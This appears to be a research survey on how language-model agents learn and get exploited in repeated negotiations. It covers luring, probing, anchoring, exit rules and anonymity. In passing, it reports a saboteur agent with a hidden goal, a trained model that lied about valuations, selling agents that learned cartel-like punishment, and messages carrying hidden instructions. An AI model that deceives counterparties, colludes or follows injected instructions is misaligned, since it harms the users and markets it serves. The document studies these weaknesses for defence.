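A language-model agent usually bargains in a few messages and may never meet the same counterparty again, whereas a bidding tool repeats one small decision thousands of times. A counterparty can steer the agent's learning only if the agent changes its behaviour in response to past results. In experiments, language-model agents often bargain badly, but they mostly lose money in their first deal, before they have any results to learn from.

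Repeated dealings are still common enough for the question to matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses AI agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

### Where an agent can learn

A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so its behaviour can then adapt only through changes in the text it receives. Further training changes the weights, and a developer can also replace the model or its instructions for every user at once.

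| Where learning happens | What changes | Attack that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Within one conversation | The transcript the model reads before each reply | Working out the agent's limit from its answers to a few offers |
| In memory carried between deals | Notes, summaries or scores that the software adds to later prompts | Luring, probing and teaching a low price, with each deal as one round |
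| In training on deal outcomes | The model's weights | Refusing good offers so that training favours better terms for the other side |
| In a developer's revision of all copies | The model or its instructions, for everyone | Studying one copy and using the results against the others until the next revision |

A conversation about a single item ends with the sale, so a seller can't use it to give items away and recover the cost later. The seller can still probe for the buyer's limit. Okumura's seller may need thousands of rounds to find a buyer's value, because a no-regret learner reacts slowly to small gains. A language-model buyer can answer an offer with a counteroffer and an explanation, and either may reveal more than a yes or no.

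Agents that remember past deals come closest to the setting the theory describes. A purchasing agent that orders from one supplier every week goes through 52 rounds a year. The supplier recognises its account, and the value of the product may barely change. A no-regret buyer can lose nearly all its surplus under conditions like these, but the theory's examples run for thousands or millions of rounds, far more than 52.

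Training on deal outcomes makes a model more likely to repeat moves that earned more, broadly as multiplicative weights does. If the outcomes come from many counterparties, it is harder for any one of them to steer what the model learns. A buyer that refuses good offers to push prices down loses those trades, while every other buyer shares the lower prices, so only a large buyer or a group acting together has much reason to try.

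A developer's revision follows no fixed formula, so no regret bound applies to it. All copies of the agent are alike, which is dangerous because a counterparty can open its own account and try thousands of offers on its own copy without risking a real trade. This gives it something close to the simulator in Handina and colleagues' work, though the simulation will be less accurate if the agent also keeps private notes or instructions.

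### Do language models have low regret?

The main early evidence comes from *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park and colleagues, 2024), in which models made repeated choices and were told after each round what every option would have earned. Their regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds on a large share of the payoff sequences, including some that changed arbitrarily. Regret also grew this slowly in many repeated games, where models playing each other tended towards equilibrium in the long run.

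Park and colleagues also offer a possible explanation. Training on text teaches a model to imitate human decisions, and a model that does this will have low regret under certain assumptions about the training and the people who made those decisions. This is weaker evidence about bargaining, where an agent sees only what its own offers earned and can choose among countless things to say.

How a model learns also depends on how the software describes the past. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) compared eight ways of presenting earlier rounds to identical agents that repeatedly chose routes through a road network where traffic slows each route. Play was steadier and closer to equilibrium when agents received a summary instead of a full transcript, their regret instead of their payoff, and only their own past choices. The same model can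 therefore follow different learning rules in different products, so a counterparty that recognises the model still doesn't know which rule it follows.

Language models show high regret in some games. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, the agents announced what they would do and then chose privately. In one game, the agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each agent gains by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others do, but all five earn 3 each if everyone orders the cheap meal and only 2 each if everyone orders the expensive one.

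One agent based on Llama 4 Maverick played this game with four based on Claude Opus 4.6. The Llama agent earned an average of 0.02 per round, and the Claude agents earned 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap meal when the Claude agents said they would, but the Claude agents then ordered the expensive one.

The averages fit a Llama agent that ordered the cheap meal in about half the rounds while the other four always ordered the expensive one. Against those moves, it would have earned 2.00 per round by always choosing the expensive meal. Its external regret was therefore about 2 per round, or 20 in total. The gap in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, which doesn't look like learning. But ten rounds are too few to be sure, because the guarantee for multiplicative weights, scaled to these payoffs, allows regret of about 23.

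Misplaced trust caused this loss from the start, so it counts as weak bargaining rather than manipulated learning. Other agents in the same study changed quickly. When all five were Claude agents, they broke 100% of their announcements in the first round of the restaurant game and only 6% in the second. Each agent kept notes about the others from round to round, so memory can produce a large change in behavior without any new training.

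### When good reasoning raises regret

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tested pairs of agents based on Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games of at least 200 rounds. Kang compared three ways of using the model:

- It chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off.
- It predicted the other side's next move and responded to that.
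- It inferred the other side's strategy from a list, then simulated future play before choosing.

By rounds 190 to 200, all three methods produced actions consistent with some Nash equilibrium in every game, except that direct choice failed in one. Kang then described a cooperative strategy to the agents and told them to expect the other side to follow it. The agents that simulated future play kept to the cooperative path in at least 99.5% of the late rounds, while agents using the other two methods never did.

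In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this success comes with high external regret. Each agent gets 3 per round when both cooperate, but an agent that defects against a cooperating partner gets 5. Each round of mutual cooperation therefore adds 2 to an agent's regret, or 400 over 200 rounds. The regret calculation holds the partner's moves fixed, so it doesn't account for the partner's likely retaliation. If both agents always defect, they have no regret but get 0 per round.

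A far-sighted buyer that refuses good offers to keep later prices low can also fail a regret test. An agent that fails may be learning poorly, or it may be planning for later gains that the test doesn't count. To tell which, researchers have to look at what the agent earned and how the other side would have reacted to different choices.

Kang also proves that, under certain conditions, agents that infer the other side's strategy and plan against it eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. But an equilibrium can leave the buyer with almost no surplus. For example, a seller that always charges just below the buyer's value can be in equilibrium with a buyer that always accepts. The proof also requires each agent's list of possible strategies to include the one the other side uses, and a counterparty that plans against the agent could choose a strategy that isn't on the list.

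### Learning from one negotiation to the next

Without extra help, models may learn little between deals. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate a sale 20 times. The agents could see all their earlier negotiations. In the main setting, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63, so each deal created a surplus of 20. The researchers tried 49 combinations of instructions, such as "cunning" or "fully rational". In most cases, an agent's earnings hardly changed between the first five deals and the last five.

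Liu, Wang and colleagues also built a version of the agent that earned more, so the agents with flat earnings still had room to improve. Before each message, this version drafts five possible moves. The software plays out the rest of the negotiation after each draft, using a second model that imitates how the opponent has behaved in earlier deals. The agent then makes the move with the best simulated result. In a second game, where both sides could gain by swapping resources, the combined gain was highest when both agents used this method.

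The method follows smooth fictitious play, a rule that responds to the opponent's average past behaviour and adds some random noise. The paper shows that this rule has no regret, but overstates the protection by saying that the noise keeps opponents from exploiting it. The rule is equivalent to follow-the-perturbed-leader, which is mean-based, so it is open to luring. If the buyer's budget is fixed, Okumura's strategy also works against any no-regret rule.

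The negotiating agent may be less predictable than the no-regret rule. The rule's guarantee covers games with a short list of actions, and the agent only approximates the rule in conversation. The agent also adds no noise to the simulated results, because drafting and simulation are already random.

Other researchers train models directly for low regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) describes two earlier results. In the first, further training on regret helped models adapt to tasks that have no opponent. The second is a proof, in a simplified setting, that training for low external regret reproduces follow-the-regularized-leader. That family of rules includes multiplicative weights, so this training could make an agent easier to lure.

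The 2026 paper instead studies training for low swap regret, which would limit what a counterparty gains by luring the agent. Its network has a single layer and is far simpler than a working language model.

### Losses from weak bargaining

Most measured losses don't depend on repeated negotiation. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a seller who didn't. They compared the results with a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given what it can infer about the other.

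The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before subtracting the cost of delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. At the delay costs the experiment assumed, this lost 21% to 34% of the possible surplus.

The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest. The strongest models took slightly longer to agree than the weakest but captured more of the surplus before delay costs (98.9% versus 91.0%).

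The split of the surplus depended on which company made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other companies' strongest models. A buyer that could recognise this model would know to bargain hard with it, and would keep that advantage until Alibaba changed the model.

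The instructions mattered even more. Each agent's prompt stated how fast a deal would lose value with delay, and both sides knew these rates. The rates accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could explain. As with the reference points in Kamp and colleagues' simulations, a setting that looks technical can largely determine the price. The split also changed when the agents could exchange only numerical offers, with no conversation. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

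Liang and Xu also describe Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of Anthropic employees. More capable agents sold for more and bought for less than weaker ones. In Liang and Xu's own experiment, capability also helped when both models came from the same company. When a stronger and a weaker model swapped roles, the division of the surplus shifted by roughly 17 percentage points. Changing only the buyer made less difference in one pairing. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. When the models came from different companies, the more capable one didn't reliably get the larger share.

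Agents can also lose surplus that nobody gains. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models from May 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and a specially written Bayesian program. In groups of three, they traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the largest possible gain and language models at best 62%. Overall, GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The Bayesian program captured 74% to 80% across all versions.

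The language models made cautious offers that usually left the other side a good gain, and other players accepted most of them. The Bayesian program made greedier offers and was refused more often, yet its groups earned more. It uses each acceptance or refusal to rule out some of the values other players might have.

Each group contained only one type of player, so the study doesn't show how much the program could take from a language model. An agent that accepts most offers might do badly against the program. But the program assumes others accept every trade that benefits them, so a patient partner could mislead it by refusing some of those trades, as buyers do to sellers that learn their prices.

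### Opening prices and one-sided concessions

Bargainers can also get a worse deal because of the first number mentioned. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour and warranty. Each agent had randomly chosen priorities. The main tests used the model Qwen3-235B.

Across 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price correlated strongly with the first price either agent proposed, and only weakly with how much either side cared about price. This correlation doesn't show how much a buyer would save by opening lower.

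Anchoring, the influence of an opening price, resembles luring because early terms affect later ones, but the cause is different. Luring works by building up an agent's past gains, while an anchored agent moves towards a price that has never earned it anything, and can do so in its first negotiation.

The sellers also made concessions without getting anything in return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that conceded on the model or interior received almost the same price as those that didn't, differing by less than $1,000 on average. In a second experiment, the agents had to pair every concession with a demand before making an offer. The deals were no more efficient, and informed agents more often failed to reach one.

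These are failures of weak bargaining, and they have appeared elsewhere. Cosentino and colleagues cite Zhu and others (2025), who found that agents in automated consumer sales exceeded their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals.

### Offers that reveal a limit

Cosentino and colleagues also gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. In the results, 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

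| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's average result | Seller's average result | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The buyer did better when only the seller knew what the buyer wanted, by more than three standard errors, even though this knowledge should let a seller charge more. The seller did slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance. In their written reasoning, the agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but sellers tended to use this knowledge to accommodate the buyer.

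A buyer can't rely on such a generous seller. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller on the profit from its deals. The seller had one item and negotiated separately with three buyers, with too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. One buyer could pay 40% to 55% of the list price, another 65% to 80%, and the richest 100% to 115%. The software kept every opening bid between 25% and 30% of the list price so that bids revealed little about the buyers' budgets.

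The seller's reward was the share it captured of the gap between its cost and the list price. It got nothing if no deal closed and −1 if it broke a rule, for example by offering to sell below cost. Training took 72 updates:

1. In the first 12, the seller learned not to sell below cost. This error fell from about 25% of negotiations to 0.5%.
2. By update 30, it had learned to close more deals, 62% instead of 46%, but with little profit.
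3. By update 72, it captured about 68% of the gap in the deals it closed, up from about 15% at update 30. It also made 97% of its deals with the richest buyer, up from 56%.

In one example, the item cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The richest buyer had a budget of $38.37 and opened at $10.45. The seller replied that it couldn't accept less than the list price, and the buyer raised its bid to $18.00. The seller then offered the item to another buyer at the list price.

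The buyers revealed their limits through their counteroffers. The seller's task was much easier than finding an exact value, because only the richest buyer could pay the list price. A seller that held out for that price would eventually find that buyer. But the seller here could send each buyer at most three messages, whereas Okumura's test can take thousands of rounds.

The loss comes from disclosure and anchoring. The buyers had fixed weights and no memory of earlier sales, so the seller had no learning to exploit. Fixed buyers also couldn't steer the seller's training. If a company trained its seller on live deals, buyers who refused everything above half the list price could make low prices more profitable for the seller.

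### Trust carried between deals

An agent's memory can hold prices and also judgements about other agents. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had groups of five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. The others kept only a trust score for each group member from one project to the next.

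In the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth project. But the scores didn't reliably help unless the agents were also told how to use them. In one of the settings where instructions helped most, agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement in 68.5% of negotiations when they had both scores and instructions, compared with 45.0% with scores alone and 45.5% without scores.

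The saboteur blocked deals but took no surplus for itself. An adversary that wanted surplus could deal fairly until the others trusted it, then demand terms that were worse for them. This would be a form of luring, and how well it worked would depend on how the agents updated their scores.

Two of the three scoring methods keep 70% of the old score and add 30% of the latest assessment. A score that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.92 after five perfect assessments, and two of the worst possible assessments then cut it to 0.45. After 50 perfect assessments the score is almost 1, but two of the worst still cut it to 0.49. A mean-based learner, by contrast, would tolerate bad terms for about ten times as long after 50 free items as after five. A short memory limits how much credit a counterparty can build up, although Brown and colleagues' work suggests it also makes a learner easier to probe.

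### Counterparties that plan over many rounds

None of these experiments sets a learning agent against a counterparty that plans many rounds ahead to exploit how the agent learns.

| Study | Rounds or deals with the same partners | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cosentino and colleagues | One deal | The same model |
| Liang and Xu | One deal | The same model or another one |
| Qian and colleagues | One game of nine turns | The same type of player |
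| Liu, Chen and colleagues | One deal | A seller trained against fixed buyers |
| Shi and colleagues | 10 rounds | The same model or another one |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 20 deals | Agents that adapt to past deals |
| Sarker and colleagues | 20 negotiations | Four others, one of them a saboteur |
| Kang | At least 200 rounds | A copy that uses the same method |

Liu, Wang and colleagues come closest to studying luring in bargaining. Their agent looks for its best response to the opponent's past behaviour, but only within the current negotiation. Luring requires an agent to give up profit in one deal to change how the opponent behaves in later ones, and theirs never does this. Kang's study includes an agent that plans further ahead and simpler agents that it might exploit, but each plays only against its own kind.

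Twenty deals would also be too few to show the slow learning in the theory. Suppose the seller with a cost of 43 offers the item for 62 in every deal to a buyer with a budget of 63. A buyer using multiplicative weights with the usual step size would accept half the time at first and about 55% of the time after 20 deals. A language model might accept in the first deal because 62 is within its budget, without having learned anything. In both cases, the seller takes 95% of the surplus from each sale.

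An experiment could isolate steered learning by using two copies of the same agent and erasing one copy's memory after every deal. A seller could demand 60 in each of ten deals and then become willing to accept 50. If the copy with memory kept offering 60 while the other copy bargained the price down, the difference in price would measure what the seller gained from the agent's memory.

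## What deployed agents would need to change

A buyer that follows Okumura's explore-exploit-punish rule (EEP) tests each action, settles on the best, and leaves a seller for good if terms become clearly worse than those it tested. Okumura proves that the rule is partially safe, so no single seller strategy can take nearly all the surplus at every possible value. The proof covers a buyer that trades with one seller for a known number of rounds, faces steady terms if the seller is honest, and can leave at no cost. An agent that orders supplies for a small business every week meets few of these conditions.

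| What the proof assumes | What a deployed agent has | What would narrow the gap | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many rounds with one seller | Perhaps 52 orders a year | Pooling records across users | Inference |
| A known horizon, or restarts that the seller can't link | An open-ended account with a name and address | Lasting identifiers for sellers, unlinkable ones for buyers | Published identifiers; the uneven use is an inference |
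| Steady terms from an honest seller | Costs and prices that move | Change detection, set against other sellers' prices | Published detectors; the comparison is an inference |
| Free exit, which the seller expects | A user who needs the goods and can overrule the agent | A pause or a switch of supplier, approved in advance | Inference |
| A value that only the buyer knows | A limit in the prompt of the model that negotiates | A separate component that sets prices | Published for freight |

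### Pooling thin records

EEP needs far more deals than most buyers make. With Okumura's settings and two actions, buying or staying out, an agent ordering once a week for a year would spend 44 of the 52 weeks testing and buy nothing in 22 of those 44. The rule stops trading only if the average price rises by more than its margin of error. That margin would be about 0.6 here, and prices in the model never exceed 0.5, so no price rise could make the agent leave.

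If 10,000 such users share their records and the supplier offers them all the same terms, testing takes about 6% of their combined 520,000 orders a year, and the margin of error falls to about 0.04. Okumura studies a single learner, so applying the rule's settings to pooled records is an inference. Pooling also creates new problems.

The supplier might treat users differently. If it raises the price by 0.2 for only 100 of them, the pooled average rises by 0.002, well within the margin. The pool would have to compare prices across users as well as with past prices.

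The users also share a policy, so a supplier that finds a weakness in one copy can use it on all 10,000. EEP is less vulnerable to this than most rules, because Okumura's proof already assumes that the seller knows the rule. The risk is in behavior that EEP doesn't control, such as how a language model reacts to a false deadline.

Joint punishment is risky too. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a large population whose members meet at random, see each other's records, and either cooperate or cheat. Everyone will cooperate if they know that one case of cheating would make everyone cheat forever, but then a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If each of 10,000 agents had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each week, and any alarm made all of them leave the supplier, they would almost certainly leave in the first week. A pool should therefore act together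 only on evidence from many users.

### Recognising sellers but not buyers

EEP uses the number of rounds to decide how long to test, but an agent with an open-ended account doesn't know that number. The usual solution is to run the rule for 1 round, then restart it for 2, then 4, and so on. Okumura notes that this keeps EEP partially safe if the learner can restart without revealing its identity to the seller.

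An example suggests why recognition matters. Suppose the buyer's value is either 0.2 or 0.4, and the seller charges 0.3 throughout the run of 1,024 rounds. The buyer learns to buy if its value is 0.4 and to stay out if it is 0.2, so the seller knows the value by round 2,047. From the first round of every later run, the seller can then charge 0.39 to a high-value buyer or 0.19 to a low-value one. The price never rises within a run, so the buyer never punishes the seller, who takes nearly all the surplus over a million rounds.

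The buyer therefore wants to recognise the seller without being recognised itself. A seller that can open a new account under another name escapes any punishment tied to the old one. Friedman and Resnick show that when names are fixed, players can sustain almost full cooperation by punishing only those who misbehaved. If players can change names freely, newcomers have to accept poor treatment at first, which makes a new name worth less than an old one with a good record. When a tenth of the players leave each period and newcomers replace them, this treatment loses about 5% of the gains from cooperation. They prove that no equilibrium does substantially better when the population is large and mistakes are rare but possible.

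In trade, a new seller might pay its dues through low introductory prices, but a seller can also use cheap early offers to lure a mean-based buyer. An agent that demands introductory discounts should therefore leave them out of the record it uses to decide whether to keep buying.

An entry fee would also discourage name changes, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee large enough to deter the rich keeps others out. They prefer an identifier that each participant can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs the new identifier without seeing it, so even the intermediary can't connect the two.

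Enforcing identity is harder with AI agents. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies of it, so nobody can enforce one identity per running copy without tying that identity to hardware. For trade, tying the identity to the firm that receives the money would be enough.

Giving buyers the same kind of identifier would defeat the purpose, since the seller could follow each buyer from one run to the next. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes partial identifiers, which distinguish groups of agents without identifying any one member. A seller that sees only the group is in a position similar to Braverman and colleagues' setting of many indistinguishable buyers, where a resistant learning rule can limit the seller to Myerson revenue. A buyer can also be anonymous to sellers and still be held accountable for its conduct. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI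 Agents* (2026) describes national infrastructure in China that hides an agent's identity from every business involved and discloses it only to a legally authorised authority.

The proposal to give sellers lasting identifiers and buyers partial ones is an inference from these results, and ordinary commerce makes it hard to carry out. A delivery address or payment card identifies a buyer as well as any account name, unless a platform buys in its own name and passes the goods on. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged identity schemes for agents too new to assess.

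### Telling a price rise from a trap

Even honest counterparties sometimes change their prices suddenly. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) report in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* that diesel futures rose 14% in one day during the 2026 disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, and that freight brokers had to revise their target rates across hundreds of open negotiations. An agent that compared each haulier's new rate with last month's might have stopped dealing with every haulier. Okumura leaves open whether a rule can be partially safe and also learn well when honest counterparties change their terms.

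Change detection offers part of an answer. The detector tries every possible break point in the price history and measures how much better two averages, one before the break and one after, fit the data than a single average. It raises an alarm when the improvement passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but detects real changes later.

Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, give an explicit bound on this delay. If the detector already knows the normal price distribution, it needs at most

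$$d = \left\lceil \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\left(\sqrt{\beta} + \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_D)}\right)^2 \right\rceil$$

observations after the change. Here $\Delta$ is the change in the average price and $\sigma$ measures the usual variation. The chance of a longer delay is at most $\delta_D$, and the threshold $\beta$ grows with the logarithm of the horizon divided by the allowed chance of a false alarm.

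With both error probabilities set to 1%, the bound for an agent with 52 weekly orders is 27 orders if the price rises by two standard deviations and 107 if it rises by one. For the pool of 10,000 users, the bound for the smaller rise is 164 orders, which the pool places in less than three hours. If the pool first has to learn what is normal, the guarantee requires about 1,465 orders before the change, roughly a day's worth, and detection may take up to as many again after it. These are worst-case bounds, and Huang and Veeravalli's simulations detected changes sooner.

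*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restarts the agent's learning rule from scratch after an alarm. It also makes the agent try each of a set of actions on a schedule, because a learner that has settled on one option won't notice changes in the others. With two suppliers and 5% of orders set aside for this, each supplier gets one scheduled order in every 40. The detector uses only the scheduled orders, so a weekly buyer would need more than 20 years to collect 27 observations of either supplier. The pool would collect 164 in about five days.

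The guarantee covers changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. It doesn't cover a seller that times its price changes to exploit the learner's restarts. The seller could raise the price from 0.2 to 0.25, wait for the restart, and raise it again. After each restart, the learner would find that buying at the new price is still better than not buying, until the price reached the buyer's value.

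The agent therefore needs to know why the price rose as well as when. It can run the detector on the difference between this seller's price and other sellers' prices for the same goods, since a fuel shock raises every seller's price, while a seller exploiting one buyer raises only its own. The result is still only an inference, and it will be wrong if the sellers raise their prices together to exploit the buyer.

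### Leaving without hurting the user

In Okumura's model, staying out has a payoff of zero and harms nobody, but a business that stops buying packaging can't ship its products. How much the buyer would lose by leaving also determines whether a seller believes the buyer will leave.

Suppose a buyer values each order at 0.4, has been paying 0.2, and expects to place 100 more orders. At 0.2, it would gain 20 from those orders. The seller raises the price to 0.39, and the agent responds after ten orders. A rival sells the same item for 0.25, and the time and paperwork of switching are worth 1 to the user.

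| Agent's response | Buyer's gain if the seller gives way | Buyer's gain if the seller keeps charging 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps buying | No reason to give way | 1.0 |
| Stops for good | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pauses for ten orders, and again after every ten at the high price | 16.1 | 0.5 |
| Refuses any price above 0.3 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| Switches to the rival | 12.6 | 12.6 |

A seller that gives way returns to 0.2 after the first pause, or cuts its price to 0.3 to meet the cap.

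Stopping for good helps the buyer only by deterring a price rise, so it is the worst response once the price has risen. If the seller is sure the agent will stop buying after a rise, it never raises the price and the buyer gains the full 20. But a user who sees the agent turn down a small gain forever has good reason to overrule it, and a seller that expects this will raise the price anyway.

A pause is easier to believe. If the seller charges 0.39 for ten orders, it gains an extra 1.9, but a pause of ten orders then costs it 2.0, so raising the price leaves it worse off. In general, if the agent takes $d$ orders to respond to a rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and the seller has no costs, the pause has to last at least $d(p_1 - p_0)/p_0$ orders. Slower detection therefore requires longer pauses. The user has to be able to go that long without buying, and a stock of the item would help.

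A price cap needs no learning at all, but it invites the seller to charge exactly the cap. Switching is the only response in the table that protects the buyer whatever the seller does. With a rival at price $w$, a switching cost of $k$ and $N$ orders left, a buyer that can switch at once loses at most

$$N(w - p_0) + k$$

compared with the old terms. Here that is 6 out of 20. The ten orders at 0.39 raise the loss to 7.4. The rival also limits what the first seller can charge, since above 0.26 the buyer does better by switching. This protection depends on the rival's offer staying open, and on the rival not using the same tactics once the buyer arrives.

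The user should approve the response in advance, including the longest pause and the fallback supplier. Ordinary code should then enforce it, because language models don't reliably refuse bad deals. In Sarker and colleagues' baseline negotiations, groups of GPT-5.4-Mini agents without reasoning reached agreement 99.5% of the time. The rate of agreements in which an agent accepted less than its own walk-away value was 67.8%, and it fell to 14.7% with reasoning switched on.

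The seller also has to know about the rule, because punishment only deters sellers who expect it. A platform could publish its rule and a record of the times it acted on it. A pool of users would build up that record much faster than a single buyer could.

### Keeping the limit out of the conversation

A seller negotiating with a language model may only have to ask for the buyer's limit, because developers often put it in the prompt. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, does this and relies on an instruction that messages "must not reveal private information" to keep the limit secret. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also puts each agent's limit in its prompt.

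Nguyen and colleagues built a freight broker in which a fixed formula sets every offer and a language model only puts the offers into words. The wording of a haulier's message can't raise the offer, even if the message contains hidden instructions that would mislead a language model. In simulated freight negotiations, the formula reached agreement about as often and saved about as much money as a 20-billion-parameter language model that chose its own prices.

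The formula can still reveal a limit through its offers. For example, a load might have a minimum rate of \$2,000, a target of \$2,060 and a ceiling of \$2,120. With ten rounds and the settings in the paper, the broker first offers \$2,006 and then raises its offer by \$6 each round. A haulier that knows the formula can work out the \$2,060 target from the first two offers, or wait for the last round, when the broker offers it. The \$2,120 ceiling stays hidden because the offers don't depend on it.

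Random variation in the offers would make the target harder to infer, but the language model shouldn't generate the randomness itself. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), six models played matching pennies with unequal prizes, a game in which a predictable player loses. An opponent fitted to half of each model's replies earned 16% to 56% more than its equilibrium payoff against the other half. When the models could use a randomizer, the opponent's gain ranged from −1.5% to 14%.

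Developers can also give the agent a limit that does less damage if a seller discovers it. The prompt in *Used Car Salesbots?* tells each buyer that it can always buy from the market at its limit price if the bargaining fails. In the example with the rival supplier, an agent built this way would be given a limit of 0.26 and never see the user's true value of 0.4. Even if a seller's probing revealed the limit exactly, the user would keep at least 0.14 per order. It is an inference that this design would protect against probing, and developers would need to update the limit whenever the outside offer changes.

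### When sellers punish each other

A buyer can protect itself from a seller by noticing when terms get worse and responding, even at a cost to itself. The same ability can help sellers that watch each other's prices sustain a cartel, because no seller gains by cutting its price first if the others respond with deeper cuts.

Calvano and others (2020) found that Q-learners, programs that keep updating an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, learn to punish price cuts without being told to collude. Tran and Yu confirmed this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026). They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the two markets. The rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first seller lost money by cutting its price.

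Tran and Yu then used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices, some against a seller that copied their last price and others against one that kept undercutting them. When two copies of the same trained model met, both kinds of pair charged about twice their cost and earned about 50% more than competitive profits. But they responded differently to price cuts. Between agents trained against the copying rival, a forced 10% price cut was profitable because neither agent responded to cuts. Agents trained against the undercutter had learned to match cuts, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

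Those agents had learned a defence against a rival that cheated, and the same defence enforced a cartel when they met similar agents. The enforcement was weak, since price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also finds that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. But many firms may deploy the same model with the same settings, which removes some of the differences that would otherwise break a cartel.

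Removing punishment rules from selling agents wouldn't guarantee competitive prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites a proof that if one seller uses any no-regret rule and its rival roughly optimises against it, prices rise above the competitive level. Sellers may also exploit buyers' agents without planning to. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers independently learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of language-model shoppers.

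These results suggest that exit rules should respond only to the terms a trading partner offers, and that selling agents should never use them against a competitor's price cuts. Pooled buyers also need some restraint, because they become a buyers' cartel if they jointly refuse fair prices to push prices lower. Neither rule comes from the sources, but testing a selling agent with Tran and Yu's forced price cuts would show whether it follows the first.

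### Testing against a trained counterparty

A developer can compare how much surplus an agent keeps against a counterparty trained to exploit it with how much it keeps in a market that doesn't react. Prompting another language model to bargain hard isn't enough, because Cosentino and colleagues' agents gained little from knowing the other side's priorities. Training makes a large difference. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter buyer faced a seller that begged for a quick deal. The buyer scored 0.15 for bargaining down the price before training and 0.70 after, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

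The closest precedent is *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025). In its game, two agents repeatedly exchange messages and divide coins that are worth more to one of them. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take a growing share at the larger one's expense, sometimes by lying about which of them valued the coins more. The researchers then trained a new model against an agent that answers greed with greed and returns to cooperation when the other side does. The best strategy the new model could learn against it was to cooperate. The method that produced the reciprocating agent isn't yet dependable, since two of its eight training runs ended in greedy play.

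Nobody in these studies measured extraction over a long trading relationship from a buyer with a private value. A test of that could work as follows:

1. Freeze the agent's model, instructions and exit rules, but let its memory change from deal to deal as it would in use.
2. Draw a private value for each simulated user and hide it from the seller.
3. Train the seller on its total income from a whole series of deals, so that it can profit by giving something up early.
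4. Measure the agent's gain on new users that the seller didn't meet in training.
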